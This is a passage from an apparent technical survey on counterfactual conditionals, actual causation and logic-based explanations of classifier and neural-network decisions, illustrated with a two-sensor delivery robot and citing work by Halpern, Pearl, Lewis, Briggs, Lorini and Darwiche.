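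In 1998, David Galles and Pearl claimed that causal models without loops add no restrictions on counterfactuals beyond those in Lewis's framework. Halpern finds this true only in a limited sense. From any loop-free causal model, he builds a closest-world structure in which every assignment of values is a world. The closest world where X = x is the one we get by setting X to x and solving the equations. He also builds a causal model from any structure of a certain kind. In both cases, the model and the structure give the same truth value to every conditional whose antecedent assigns particular values to one or more variables, such as "if the camera had seen nothing and the lidar alarm had stayed off".

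But these structures are only a subclass of Lewis's. The difference shows up in the axioms that Halpern uses for interventions, three of which Galles and Pearl introduced:

| Axiom | What it requires | In closest-world structures |
|---|---|---|
| Definiteness | After an intervention, each variable has some definite value | Needs a unique closest world |
| Equality | After an intervention, no variable has two values | Holds if every combination of values is a world |
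| Effectiveness | Setting X to x makes X = x | Holds |
| Composition | If setting X to x would give W = w and Y = y, then setting W to w as well still gives Y = y | Holds |
| Reversibility | Suppose X is set to x. If setting W to w would then give Y = y, and setting Y to y would give W = w, then Y = y already holds without either further change | Can fail |

These axioms and propositional logic are enough to derive every formula that is valid in models whose equations have exactly one solution under every intervention. Loop-free models satisfy one further axiom, which rules out circular influence.

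Lewis's definition allows orderings of worlds in which reversibility fails. Suppose three variables are all 0 in the actual world, only the first is 1 in the next closest world, and all three are 1 in the world after that. If the first two variables were 1, the third would be 1 too, and if the first and third were 1, the second would be 1 too. But if only the first were set to 1, the others would stay at 0. The second and third variables would each bring about the other, which cannot happen in a loop-free model because one of them must come earlier.

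Some causal models have no closest-world counterpart. In Halpern's example, three variables form a circle, and each is 1 exactly when the one before it is 1 and the one after it is 0. The equations have a single solution under every intervention. Setting X₁ to 1 gives X₂ = 1 and X₃ = 0, setting X₂ to 1 gives X₃ = 1 and X₁ = 0, and setting X₃ to 1 gives X₁ = 1 and X₂ = 0. Suppose a closeness ordering gave these results, and consider a closest world where at least one variable is 1. If X₁ is 1 there, this is also a closest world where X₁ = 1, so X₂ = 1 and X₃ = 0. But then it is also a closest world where X₂ = 1, so X₃ must be 1, which contradicts X₃ = 0. Starting from X₂ or X₃ leads to the same kind of contradiction.

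Galles and Pearl missed this because they had set aside one of Lewis's axioms. They considered it irrelevant because it has "or" in its antecedent, which their language did not allow. A proof can still use such an axiom in an intermediate step, as this one does when it considers worlds where at least one variable is 1.

Halpern knows of no realistic situation that calls for a model like this, and he suspects that the looped models that arise in practice will fit Lewis's framework. Jiji Zhang found two conditions that a causal model must meet to have a closest-world counterpart, but they are not sufficient, since Halpern's circular model meets both. A model with loops can also have several solutions after an intervention, which is like having several closest worlds. *Beyond But-for Test* (Liu, Shao and Liao, 2026) deals with this in networks of arguments that attack one another. It distinguishes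 conditionals that hold in all the solutions, as Lewis would require, from those that hold in at least one. Like Halpern and Pearl's approach, it also keeps some arguments at their actual status to find preempting causes.

### Antecedents with "or" and "not"

An intervention has to give each variable it changes a definite value. We cannot tell which equation to replace for "if the camera or the lidar had seen nothing". This causes no special difficulty in Lewis's account, because we look for the closest worlds where the whole antecedent is true.

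Briggs (2012), in *Interventionist counterfactuals*, extends interventions to disjunctive antecedents with an axiom on which "If A or A′ held, B would hold" is true exactly when B would hold after making A true, after making A′ true, and after making both true. In context 11, the robot would still have detoured if either sensor alone had detected nothing, but not if both had. The axiom therefore makes "If the camera or the lidar had detected nothing, the robot would still have detoured" false. Lewis's account makes the same sentence true if closeness depends on the number of changed readings, because a world where one sensor detects nothing is closer than a world where both do.

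Under Briggs's axiom, "if A or A′, then B" implies both "if A, then B" and "if A′, then B". This inference, called simplification, sounds right in many everyday cases, but it has an awkward consequence if we can also replace an antecedent with a logically equivalent one. "The match is struck" is equivalent to "the match is struck, or it is struck and wet". By substituting and then simplifying, we can get from "if the match had been struck, it would have lit" to "if the match had been struck while wet, it would have lit". So we have to give up one of the two rules. Most authors reject simplification, while Briggs rejects substitution.

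Halpern and Pass object that it is unclear why the axiom is appropriate and that Briggs does not try to justify it. Briggs does offer an independent reason to restrict substitution. Two antecedents are exactly equivalent only if the same specific states make them true, and the states in which someone strikes a match differ from those in which someone strikes a wet one. This supports rejecting substitution but does not show that "or" in ordinary speech includes the case where both alternatives hold.

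The extension also invalidates modus ponens, the rule that lets us infer B from A and "if A, then B". Suppose that only the camera detects an obstacle (context 10), and consider "if the camera alarm were on, then, if the camera had seen nothing, the robot would have detoured". This is true in Briggs's semantics, because intervening on the alarm disconnects it from the camera. The camera alarm is on, but it is false that, if the camera had seen nothing, the robot would have detoured. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Counterfactuals*, most theorists accept modus ponens for simple counterfactuals, and complications arise when one conditional contains another.

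The failure conflicts with Lewis's requirement that no world be closer to a given world than that world is to itself. Setting a variable to the value it already has changes no values, but it does change the variable's equation, so later interventions can have different results. *Interventionist counterfactuals and the nearness of worlds* therefore considers giving up the nearness interpretation.

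"Not" causes similar trouble when a variable has more than two values. In an example from Halpern and Pass, X can be 0, 1 or 2, Y always equals X, and both are actually 0. Halpern and Pass count a conditional with a complex antecedent as true if at least one setting of the antecedent's variables makes both the antecedent and the consequent true. So "if X were not 0, Y would be 1" and "if X were not 0, Y would be 2" are both true, because X could be 1 or 2. In Lewis's account they cannot both be true, since Y cannot be both 1 and 2 in the closest worlds where X is not 0. Under Briggs's rule, both are false. Halpern and Pass admit that their rule seems ad hoc, but they choose it because it makes their definition of causation agree with the earlier one. The same ambiguity affects questions about an agent with several options. "If the robot had not turned left" could mean that it went straight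 on, turned right or stopped.

### The two-switches experiment

In 2018, Ivano Ciardelli, Linmin Zhang and Lucas Champollion tested how people understand such antecedents. Participants read about a light with two switches, A and B, which is on whenever both switches are in the same position. Both switches were up, so the light was on. Participants judged whether a sentence about the light was true, false or indeterminate. Romoli and colleagues report these results:

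| Sentence | True | False | Indeterminate |
|---|---|---|---|
| If switch A was down, the light would be off | 66.0% | 2.3% | 31.6% |
| If switch B was down, the light would be off | 65.1% | 3.0% | 31.9% |
| If switch A or switch B was down, the light would be off | 69.3% | 3.9% | 26.8% |
| If switch A and switch B were not both up, the light would be off | 22.0% | 36.6% | 41.4% |
| If switch A and switch B were not both up, the light would be on | 21.5% | 31.5% | 47.0% |

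The percentages exclude the 38% of participants who failed a check question. Since each switch is either up or down, "A or B was down" and "A and B were not both up" are logically equivalent. The standard closest-world account must therefore assign the same truth value to the two conditionals that say the light would be off. Both are true if moving one switch is a smaller change than moving two. Under Briggs's axiom, both are false, because the light would be on if both switches were down. Most participants accepted the conditional with "or", as in the closest-world account, but few accepted the one with "not both", so neither theory fits both results.

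Ciardelli, Zhang and Champollion gave up the idea of minimal change. They combined interventions with a semantics in which "or" introduces separate alternatives that a listener considers in turn. In *Complex antecedents and probabilities in causal counterfactuals*, Lassiter argues that this account makes several wrong predictions, and that antecedents often don't specify which intervention the speaker has in mind. In *Causal Modeling Semantics for Counterfactuals with Disjunctive Antecedents*, Rosella and Sprenger (2023) instead assign the counterfactual a probability by averaging over the interventions that would make its antecedent true. In context 11, three interventions would make "the camera or the lidar had seen nothing" true, and the robot still detours under two of them. With equal weights, the probability of a detour would be 2/3.

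Romoli and colleagues defend minimal change. In their own experiments, which used a simpler scenario, people judged conditionals with an explicit "not" differently from equivalent ones without it, even when the antecedent had no "or" or "and". They conclude that negation can also introduce alternatives, depending on the question under discussion. They also conclude that the results do not count against the closest-worlds approach itself.

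They also have to explain a harder result from Katrin Schulz. In her scenario, switch A was up, switch B was down and the power was off. Participants judged the claim that the light would still be off if the power was on and the switches were not both up. The smallest change is to restore the power and leave the switches alone, which makes the claim true. But 59% rated it false and only 26% rated it true. They had apparently considered the case where both switches were down, although the antecedent did not require moving a switch.

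### Backtracking

"If the robot had not detoured, the way would have been clear" sounds right to someone who trusts the robot, but it is false if we intervene, because setting D to 0 leaves the obstacle in the street and sends the robot into it. To make the sentence true, we have to keep the robot's equations and reason backward from its action. Those equations give D = 0 only in context 00, where neither sensor detects anything. This reasoning is called backtracking because it also changes the causes of the supposed event.

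Von Kügelgen and colleagues describe the choice as a dilemma. In a deterministic world, events could have happened differently only if the laws or the background conditions had been different. Interventions change the laws locally, whereas backtracking changes the background conditions. *Counterfactual Spaces* illustrates the difference with a student who skipped a revision class and failed the exam. We can ask whether the student would have passed if someone had forced them to attend, or if we had observed them attending. The answers can differ because a student who attends voluntarily may also study more.

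Backtracking often has no unique answer. In the numerical example, Y could have been 3 because U₂ was 2, which gives Z = 3 as the intervention did, or because U₁ was 2, which gives X = 2 and Z = 4. If both were 1.5, Z would be 3.5. Von Kügelgen and colleagues therefore add a probability distribution, P(u*|u), which gives the probability of each alternative context u* when the actual context is u. Contexts closer to the actual one would normally get higher probability. To answer a question, one conditions on both the actual observations and the supposed event, then calculates the other variables from the resulting distribution over u*. In the example, they use normal distributions centred on the actual values. The expected value of Z is then 3 + r/(1 + r), where r is the variance allowed for U₁ divided by the variance allowed for U₂. It is 3.5 when the variances are equal, and it approaches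 3 as r approaches 0 and 4 as r grows.

Their case for allowing backtracking rests partly on how people reason. In psychological experiments, most participants did not backtrack when asked about the effects of a supposed event, but they backtracked more when asked about its causes. Historians who ask what would have happened also avoid miracles and look for earlier circumstances that could plausibly have been different.

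The other part of the case concerns explanations of machine-learning decisions. Von Kügelgen and colleagues propose that an input x rather than x* explains why a system's output was y rather than y* if x* is the most likely way for y* to have come about. On this account, the robot in context 11 detoured rather than going straight on because both sensors detected something rather than neither. Von Kügelgen and colleagues agree that interventions are the right tool for someone who wants to change a decision. An applicant who raises their income by $5,000 to get a loan needs to know what follows from that change, including the effect on their savings, not what a higher income would have indicated about their past.

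Backtracking counterfactuals cannot show how an agent computes its decision. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that two models with the same values in every context have the same backtracking counterfactuals, even if their arrows differ. The detours of the robot with the alarms and the robot that reads both sensors at once have different actual causes, but given the same distribution P(u*|u), every backtracking question about the sensors and the detour has the same answer for both robots. Backtracking counterfactuals are also easier to estimate from data, because one needs to know only what the system does in each context.

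If an agent's choices involve chance, the dilemma no longer holds, because the agent could have acted differently under the same laws and background conditions. Pearl avoids such cases by adding hidden variables that make every model deterministic. The statistician Philip Dawid objects that these variables often correspond to nothing real, in which case counterfactuals are meaningless. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (Beckers, 2025) shows that even simple settings produce probabilistic models that no realistic variables can make deterministic. Like Dawid, Beckers rejects the artificial variables, but he still defines probabilities for counterfactuals in such models.

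Beckers requires that the model be causally complete, meaning that no relevant cause is missing. The value a variable would take under one setting of its causes then gives no information about the value it would take under another. He proves that his semantics is equivalent to two other recent proposals, one of them his own. Completeness is hard to establish for most natural systems, but Beckers argues that it can be achieved for systems people have built, including AI systems. *Axiomatizations of causal reasoning under indeterministic causal laws* (2023) suggests that the counterfactuals in his theory of indeterministic models may be closer to Lewis's than to standard interventions, because one evaluates them in worlds that differ from the actual one only in that the antecedent is true.

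### An abstract definition of cause

Halpern and Pass show that one can define actual causes without choosing between these accounts. Their definition applies to any family of models that has worlds and a rule for evaluating counterfactual conditionals. It also requires a choice of which formulas can serve as witnesses. Relative to that choice, φ is an actual cause of ψ in a world if it meets three conditions:

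- AC1′: φ and ψ both hold in that world.
- AC2′: There is a witness formula τ that holds in that world, and if φ were false and τ true, ψ would be false.
- AC3′: φ is minimal, meaning that no strictly weaker formula among the permitted ones also satisfies AC2′.

For the robot in context 11, φ is C = 1, ψ is D = 1 and τ is LA = 0. Unlike in the original definition, φ and ψ can contain "or", "not", other conditionals, or statements about what someone believes. For example, one can ask whether Alice's belief that a vaccine works caused her to take it, if the chosen framework has a rule for what would have happened had she not believed it.

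Halpern and Pass prove that, in causal models, the abstract definition gives the same verdicts as the modified Halpern–Pearl definition if witnesses are restricted to lists of variables with their values. They also prove that the two definitions agree in closest-world structures that match a loop-free causal model and keep the context fixed, if witnesses may also include statements of the form "X = x or X = x*". These statements are needed because the Halpern–Pearl definition allows any alternative value for the supposed cause, while in a closest-world structure "if X were not x" leads to whichever alternative is closest. Adding the true statement "X = x or X = x*" to the witness forces that alternative to be x*.

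The definition also works with backtracking. The robot's two sensors usually agree, because a real obstacle sets off both. Suppose we order the worlds so that the closest one to context 11 in which the lidar detects nothing is 00, an empty street. Under this ordering, the robot would have gone straight on if the lidar had detected nothing, so L = 1 is a cause of the detour, even though the software never used the lidar. If we require every witness to include U = 11, the obstacle stays where it was and L = 1 is no longer a cause. An explanation that allows backtracking can therefore include something that was only evidence of what caused the detour.

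The choice of witnesses can change the verdict even without backtracking. Halpern and Pass imagine Bob in a room with a bomb that he can defuse by entering a secret 100-digit code. He runs away, and the bomb explodes. Under the original definition, running away was a cause of the explosion, because entering the right code would have prevented it. Under the abstract definition without "or" in the witnesses, the verdict depends on what Bob would have entered in the closest world where he stayed, so running away was a cause if he knew the code but not otherwise. Halpern and Pass find this more reasonable. But if the code has only one digit and Bob can try several times, the original verdict seems better, and the version without "or" may not give it. The problem with the 100-digit code also arises for an agent with many possible sequences of actions, since for almost any failure, some sequence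 the agent had no way of finding might have prevented it.

Allowing every formula as a witness would make the definition useless. For any two true statements φ and ψ, the witness could be "φ or not ψ", which is true because φ is. If φ were false and the witness still true, ψ would have to be false, so AC2′ holds whatever φ and ψ are about. The weather in another city would satisfy the condition for causing the robot's detour. Less contrived witnesses also cause problems. In context 11, "the camera alarm is off or the lidar alarm is off" is true. Under Halpern and Pass's rule for complex antecedents in causal models, we can then set L, CA and LA all to 0. The robot then drives straight on, so the lidar's detection counts as a cause of the detour. Halpern and Pass are considering limiting how many "or"s a witness can contain, or requiring each alternative in it to be normal.

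## Sufficient reasons: modal logic for what guarantees a decision

Actual causes and counterfactual conditionals both concern what would have happened if some fact had been different. One can also ask which facts were enough to guarantee the agent's action, whatever else was true. Most work on this question deals with classifiers, which assign each input to one of several classes. A deterministic policy is a classifier whose inputs are states and whose classes are actions, so the same definitions apply to an agent's choice in a single state.

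### Abductive and contrastive explanations

Suppose an input gives a value to each of several features. A set of values is an implicant of a decision if every input with those values gets that decision. An implicant is prime if removing any of its values leaves a set that no longer guarantees the decision. An abductive explanation, also called a sufficient reason, is a prime implicant whose values all belong to the actual input. Although we can't remove any value from an abductive explanation, another one for the same decision may contain fewer values.

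A contrastive explanation is a set of actual values where changing all of them, and nothing else, can change the decision, but changing only some of them cannot.

For the delivery robot, let the features be the two sensor readings:

| Context | Action | Abductive explanations | Contrastive explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | straight on | C = 0 with L = 0 | C = 0; L = 0 |
| 01 | detour | L = 1 | L = 1 |
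| 10 | detour | C = 1 | C = 1 |
| 11 | detour | C = 1; L = 1 | C = 1 with L = 1 |

In context 11, the camera's detection and the lidar's detection each guarantee the detour whatever the other sensor reads. Each is therefore an abductive explanation, although only C = 1 is an actual cause. The robot would go straight on only if both readings changed, so the pair is the only contrastive explanation.

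Every abductive explanation shares at least one value with every contrastive explanation. Otherwise, changing only the values in the contrastive explanation could change the decision, even though the values in the abductive explanation stayed fixed and guaranteed the old one. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2023), in *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems*, use a stronger result. The abductive explanations are exactly the minimal sets that share a value with every contrastive explanation, and the same holds with the two terms exchanged. In context 00, for example, C = 0 and L = 0 are each contrastive explanations, so the only abductive explanation is the pair. Finding the contrastive explanations first is often faster than searching directly for the abductive explanation with the fewest values.

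These answers suit different purposes. A mechanic who wants to know whether the robot would still have detoured with its lidar unplugged can rely on the abductive explanation C = 1. If the obstacle was a harmless puddle and the owner wants the robot to drive through it next time, the contrastive explanation shows that correcting one sensor will not be enough. An engineer who wants to know which sensor triggered this turn needs the actual cause. The other two explanations can't identify that sensor because they depend only on the robot's table, and the robot that reads both sensors at once has the same table.

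### A modal language for classifiers

*A Unified Logical Framework for Explanations in Classifier Systems* (Liu and Lorini, 2021) expresses these definitions in modal logic. Its models consist of a set of inputs, which serve as possible worlds, and a function that gives each input a decision. Every feature is either true or false, but there can be more than two decisions. The set of inputs may leave out impossible combinations of features, such as a pregnant man.

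The formula [X]φ means that φ holds in every input with the same values as the actual one for the features in X. If X is empty, nothing stays fixed and [X] becomes □, which ranges over all the inputs. This is the necessity operator of the modal logic S5, in which every world is possible relative to every other. Whatever is necessary is then true, and whatever is possible is necessarily possible. If λ is a set of feature values and c says that the classifier makes a certain decision, the definitions are:

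- λ is a prime implicant of c if □(λ → c) is true, and □(λ′ → c) is false for every λ′ that we get by removing one value from λ.
- λ is an abductive explanation of c if λ is true and is a prime implicant of c.
- λ is a contrastive explanation of c if λ is true, [X]c is false when X contains all the features outside λ, and [X]c becomes true when we add any feature of λ to X.

In context 11, [C]D and [L]D are true but □D is false, where D is the proposition that the robot detours. All the explanations in the last row of the table follow from these three facts.

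The paper's main example is another loan applicant called Alice, who is employed, does not own her home and lives in the city centre. The bank accepts applicants who are employed and are either men or homeowners, so it rejects her. Her gender and her lack of property together form the only abductive explanation, and each by itself is a contrastive explanation. Liu and Lorini call a decision biased if an input that differs only in protected features, such as gender, would get a different decision. They prove that a decision is biased exactly when some contrastive explanation consists entirely of protected features. Alice's rejection is biased because her gender alone is a contrastive explanation.

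Liu and Lorini also define a counterfactual conditional in Lewis's style, where the closest inputs are those that share the most feature values with the actual one. A single value is a contrastive explanation exactly when the decision would have been different without it, which is the but-for test. This equivalence fails for larger sets. In context 00, the robot would have detoured if both sensors had detected something, but the pair is not a contrastive explanation because one detection would have been enough. The same conditional can handle a classifier that abstains on some inputs. If the closest inputs on which the classifier does decide all get the same decision, that is its approximate decision. They use this to model a simple kind of training, in which a new input gets the decision of the most similar training examples.

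They point out that a classifier in this sense has inputs and an output but no variables in between, so many of the disputes in the theory of causation do not arise. But the language cannot express preemption, which depends on intermediate variables such as the robot's alarms.

For a fixed, finite set of features, checking whether some classifier makes a given formula true takes time polynomial in the length of the formula, but not in the number of features. Four features give 16 inputs and 65,536 possible two-class classifiers, and a fifth feature raises the number of classifiers to more than four billion. With no limit on the number of features, the problem is complete for NEXPTIME, a class that contains problems far harder than those in NP. It becomes NP-complete if the formulas use only □, which is enough to define abductive explanations.

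### Missing inputs and unknown classifiers

Part of the input may be unknown. To cover this case, Liu and Lorini extend the language by specifying which features the classifier can see and adding an operator K for what it knows. The classifier knows a statement when the statement is true for every input that matches the actual one on the visible features. In their example, a woman who owns a flat in the city centre forgets to say whether she has a job. The classifier does not know whether to accept her, but it knows that if she is employed, it should accept her, and that her job and her property would then explain the decision. In general, the classifier knows its decision exactly when the visible values include an abductive explanation. The robot in context 11 could therefore lose either reading and still have enough information to detour.

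An observer may instead know the input but not the classifier, as is usual with a trained network. For this case, *A Logic of "Black Box" Classifier Systems* (Liu and Lorini, 2022) uses two necessity operators, one for all the inputs and the other for all the classifiers compatible with what the observer knows. In its example, an author submits a paper that is significant, original and anonymous, but unclear, and the conference's automated system accepts it. The author knows only that the system rejects papers that are not anonymous, accepts those that meet all four criteria, and never rejects a paper that meets every criterion an accepted one does.

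The system might require anonymity together with either originality or clarity, in which case originality and anonymity explain the acceptance. Or it might require significance and anonymity, in which case those two features explain it. The paper's three merits together guarantee acceptance under both rules, but they are not minimal under either. So the author knows of no abductive explanation, even though one exists under each rule. If she learns that every original and anonymous paper is accepted, she knows that one or both of those features form an explanation, but not which.

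### Changing the rules

*Model Checking Causality*, by de Lima and Lorini (2024), expresses both abductive explanations and actual causes in one language. It starts from a causal base, a set of propositional formulas that serve as causal rules. A state consists of a causal base and an assignment of true or false to every variable, where the assignment must satisfy all the rules in the base. The operation +X adds the formulas in X to the base, −X removes them, and these operations can be combined in sequence.

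Causal necessity, □φ, means that φ holds in every state with the current causal base, and it again follows the rules of S5. If π is a sequence of changes, □_π φ means that φ holds in every state with the base that π produces, so φ would be necessary if the causal rules had changed in that way.

In their example, several authors write a paper together. It is readable if at least one of them spends a lot of time on it, and high-quality if at least two do. A workshop accepts it exactly when it is readable. A conference accepts it only if it is high-quality, but might still reject it, so the causal base, unlike structural equations, need not determine every outcome. Only the first author spends a lot of time on the paper, and the workshop accepts it. Her effort and the choice of the workshop together are an abductive explanation of the acceptance. If we replace the workshop's rule with one that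 requires high quality, her effort and the choice of the workshop no longer guarantee acceptance, and a second author has to spend a lot of time on the paper too.

Comparison with Halpern's definition requires every rule to be an equation, with at most one equation for each variable. The robot's five equations meet this requirement, so they can serve as its causal base. The first is written as C ↔ U₁ and the second as L ↔ U₂, where U₁ and U₂ are the two digits of U.

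To test whether L = 1 guarantees the detour, we can add L to the base as a rule and keep the other rules. Only contexts 01 and 11 remain possible, and D is true in both. Since D is not necessary without the added rule, L = 1 is an abductive explanation in context 11. C = 1 passes the same test. The alarms can also be explanations here, and CA = 1 passes too.

To test whether C = 1 is an actual cause, we replace the equations for C and LA with ones that set both variables to 0, then check whether D is necessarily false when U₁ and U₂ keep their actual value of 1. It is, so C = 1 is an actual cause with LA = 0 as its witness. For L = 1, no such replacement makes D necessarily false. De Lima and Lorini write Halpern's modified definition as a formula that applies this test to every choice of alternative values and witnesses, and they prove that its but-for condition is correct for loop-free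 models.

Testing an abductive explanation therefore involves varying the context under fixed rules, whereas the test for an actual cause changes some of the rules and keeps the context the same. This is why L = 1 can guarantee the detour without having caused it. The test for abductive explanations resembles backtracking in that both let the context vary.

De Lima and Lorini also built a model checker, a program that tests whether a formula is true in a given state. They show that the problem is in PSPACE, meaning that it needs only a polynomial amount of memory, and they conjecture that it is as hard as any problem in that class. Their program translates the question into a formula with "for all" and "there exists", and then into a compact diagram that avoids listing the states one by one. They timed it on the explanation of the workshop's decision:

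| Authors of the paper | Variables | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 0.09 |
| 16 | 20 | 0.09 |
| 64 | 68 | 0.17 |
| 256 | 260 | 5.32 |

The largest case has about 10⁸⁰ combinations, so 5.3 seconds on a laptop is a good result. But the test used a handful of handwritten rules that treat nearly all the variables alike, and the program checked one proposed explanation without having to find it. The timings do not cover actual causes, for which the formula grows exponentially because it lists the possible witness sets. The experiment also did not involve a trained network, which would first require translating every unit's numerical weights into propositional rules.

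### The complete reason behind a decision

We can derive all the abductive and contrastive explanations of a decision from one formula, which *Logic for Explainable AI* (Darwiche, 2023) calls the complete reason. It is the weakest condition that guarantees the decision and is built only from the actual feature values, "and" and "or". For the robot in context 11, it is "C = 1 or L = 1". Each prime implicant of the complete reason is an abductive explanation. Its prime implicates, the strongest "or" statements that follow from it, give the contrastive explanations. In this example, the only prime implicate is the complete reason itself, and we have to change both readings to make it false.

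Darwiche illustrates this with a classifier that diagnoses a disease in Lara, who has diabetes, is overweight and has blood type A. The complete reason for the diagnosis is that she has diabetes and is either overweight or has blood type A. Her diabetes and weight are therefore enough for the diagnosis, as are her diabetes and blood type. To reverse it, we could change the diabetes, or change both her weight and her blood type.

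Features with more than two values complicate this. The diagnosis would change if Lara were underweight with type O blood, but not if she were underweight with type AB. Darwiche therefore also defines a general reason, which may use weaker conditions such as "blood type A or B". Any violation of one of the resulting necessary conditions changes the decision, whereas an ordinary contrastive explanation guarantees only that some violation does.

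When an agent has several actions, a contrastive explanation may lead to an action nobody asked about. Darwiche avoids this by merging all the classes except the one the person asks about, which is the foil of the why-question. Suppose a robot turned left and someone asks why it did not stop. We treat every action other than stopping as a single class and look for the smallest changes that take the robot out of that class, and so make it stop.

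If the classifier is already a logical formula of a suitable form, computing the complete reason takes time proportional to the formula's length. Compiling a trained network into such a formula is the difficult part. Darwiche's example is a small network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones in images of 256 pixels. In one image of a zero, three white pixels are enough to guarantee that the network classifies it as a zero, whatever the other 253 look like.

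### Guaranteed explanations of neural networks

*Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification*, a 2026 paper on logic-based explanation, describes the usual method for networks, which works without compiling them. It starts with all the feature values and tries to remove them one at a time. At each step, a solver checks whether the remaining values still guarantee the decision. If they don't, the removed value goes back in.

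The order of removal affects the result. In context 11, removing C = 1 first leaves L = 1 as the explanation, and removing L = 1 first leaves C = 1. Either value can be removed, but not both, so the procedure must check each feature in sequence instead of testing them separately. Each check is an NP-complete problem for common kinds of network.

Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, speed up the checks by merging neurons that behave alike into a smaller network, built so that anything sufficient for it is also sufficient for the original. When the small network is too crude to settle a question, they split some merged neurons again. This reduced the average time per image from 208 to 122 seconds for handwritten digits, and from about six and a half hours to just under three for traffic signs. With a limit of 100 seconds, the explanations for digits contained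 204 pixels on average, compared with 409 for the standard method.

They also tested Anchors and SIS, two well-known methods that look for sufficient features by sampling. At most 25% of the explanations from either method were sufficient, and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the figures were 3% and 0%. So a sampled explanation can seem convincing even though a small change elsewhere in the image would reverse the decision.

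*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) removed the need to go through the features in order. The method calculates an upper limit on how much each pixel could push the network toward another class, and discards a whole batch of pixels if their combined effect cannot overturn the decision. It then recalculates the limits for the remaining pixels and repeats. Because the limits are cautious, the result may contain unnecessary pixels, which an exact solver can remove afterwards. For one traffic-sign network, FAME without the exact solver took 7 seconds and left 322 pixels, whereas VeriX+, the leading earlier method, took 185 seconds and left 338. On another traffic-sign network, FAME's explanations were faster to compute but about 6% larger. FAME also produced the first explanations of this kind for a ResNet, a deeper type of network, trained on CIFAR-10.

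A list of 322 pixels is a valid guarantee, but it gives a person little idea of why the network made its decision. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) instead uses conditions, such as inequalities between features, that can cover many inputs at once. Its method needs only one query per explanation, but its running time rises faster than that of VeriX, the predecessor of VeriX+, as networks get deeper. In *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026) find that contrastive explanations, which identify the smallest changes that flip a decision, are also often hard to compute and, under certain assumptions, hard even to approximate.

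For agents that act repeatedly, Bassan and colleagues (2023) define an explanation that covers several steps at once. Such an explanation fixes some features in each state so that the network must choose the same sequence of actions. If a feature cannot change between two steps, fixing it in the first state also fixes it in the second, so the joint explanation can be smaller than separate explanations combined. Checking a joint explanation directly, by linking one copy of the network for each step, quickly takes too much computation. Bassan and colleagues developed shortcuts that examine fewer copies and tested them on two navigation tasks, one of them for a real-world robot.

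### Guarantees over impossible inputs

Darwiche's three white pixels guarantee the answer "zero" even for images that are neither zeros nor ones. The 2024 survey *Logic-Based Explainability* acknowledges this as a possible criticism of the whole approach, since many combinations of feature values never occur. An explanation may have to include extra features to rule out such combinations, and a contrastive explanation may propose an impossible change.

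One reply is to consider only inputs close to the actual one. The recent network methods do this, which makes the checks easier. In the main *FAME* experiments, each pixel outside the explanation could change by at most 0.05 for digits and 0.01 for traffic signs. Such an explanation guarantees that slight noise won't change the decision, but the guarantee doesn't extend to larger changes, such as a sticker on the sign.

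Another reply is to learn from data which combinations are possible. According to the survey *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022), constraints learned from data make abductive explanations smaller and contrastive explanations larger. Suppose the robot's two sensors always agree, so only contexts 00 and 11 can occur. When neither sensor detects anything, C = 0 is now enough to guarantee that the robot goes straight on, whereas before we also needed L = 0. To make it detour, we now have to change both readings. But if mud covers the camera, which a safety engineer would worry about, the sensors disagree and the robot detours although C = 0, so the smaller explanation fails.

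*Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* (2024) finds that constraints can remove redundant explanations but may make the remaining ones harder to compute. Checking only the inputs in a dataset is much easier, but the guarantee then holds only for that dataset. Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024), in *Hard to Explain*, consider explanations that have to guarantee the decision only for inputs that a second model classifies as realistic. They prove that the difficulty of explaining the classifier then depends mainly on the difficulty of explaining the second model. For a decision tree, an abductive explanation can be found in polynomial time if all inputs count, but finding one is NP-hard if the second model is a neural network.

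One can also weaken the guarantee. *On Logic-Based Explainability with Partially Specified Inputs* (2023) describes probabilistic abductive explanations, which require only that the decision stay the same with probability above some threshold. Rare inputs then matter less, but someone has to supply the probabilities.

Restricting the inputs makes □ range over fewer worlds. A passenger asking about an ordinary journey may be satisfied with a guarantee that covers only realistic streets, while someone investigating a sensor fault needs one that covers the worlds in which the sensors disagree. A guarantee is therefore incomplete unless we specify which inputs it covers.

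## Explanation and knowledge: what the person asking does not yet know

Whether a fact explains an action depends on what the person asking already knows, but whether it caused or guaranteed the action does not. The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors gives the example of Mr Johansson, who has lung cancer after working for years in asbestos manufacturing. Someone who knows that asbestos causes cancer, but not where Mr Johansson worked, needs to hear about his job. Someone who already knows about the job learns nothing from hearing about it again, but may need to hear how asbestos fibres lead to cancer. Halpern and Pearl discuss the example in *Causes and Explanations* (2005). They argue that when we look for causes, we take all the relevant facts as given and pick out the ones that brought about the outcome. An explanation gives a particular person the information she lacks to do this.

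### The definition

Halpern and Pass state a recent version of the Halpern–Pearl definition. Let E be the epistemic state of the person asking, which is the set of contexts she considers possible. Then X = x, which may consist of several facts, is an explanation of φ relative to E if it meets these conditions:

- EX1(a): In every context in E where X = x and φ both hold, at least one of the facts in X = x is an actual cause of φ or part of one.
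- EX1(b): In every context in E, setting X to x makes φ true.
- EX2: X is minimal, meaning that no smaller part of X = x satisfies both EX1(a) and EX1(b).
- EX3: X = x and φ both hold in at least one context in E.

The explanation is non-trivial if it also meets a further condition:

- EX4: In at least one context in E, φ holds but X = x does not.

EX1(a) excludes facts that merely accompany the outcome. EX1(b) requires the explanation to be enough by itself to produce the outcome. This condition resembles the test for an abductive explanation, but it uses interventions and covers only the contexts the hearer considers possible. EX2 removes unnecessary facts, EX3 excludes anything the hearer can already rule out, and EX4 excludes anything she could have worked out from the outcome alone.

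EX1(a) requires only one causal fact per context because the hearer may not know which fact was the cause. In one of Halpern and Pass's examples, someone finds the broken bottle and considers three possibilities: Suzy and Billy both threw and Suzy's rock hit first, both threw and Billy's hit first, or only Suzy threw. Neither "Suzy threw" nor "Billy threw" is an explanation, because neither throw is a cause if the other person's rock hit first. "They both threw" is an explanation, because one of the throws is a cause in every context where both threw.

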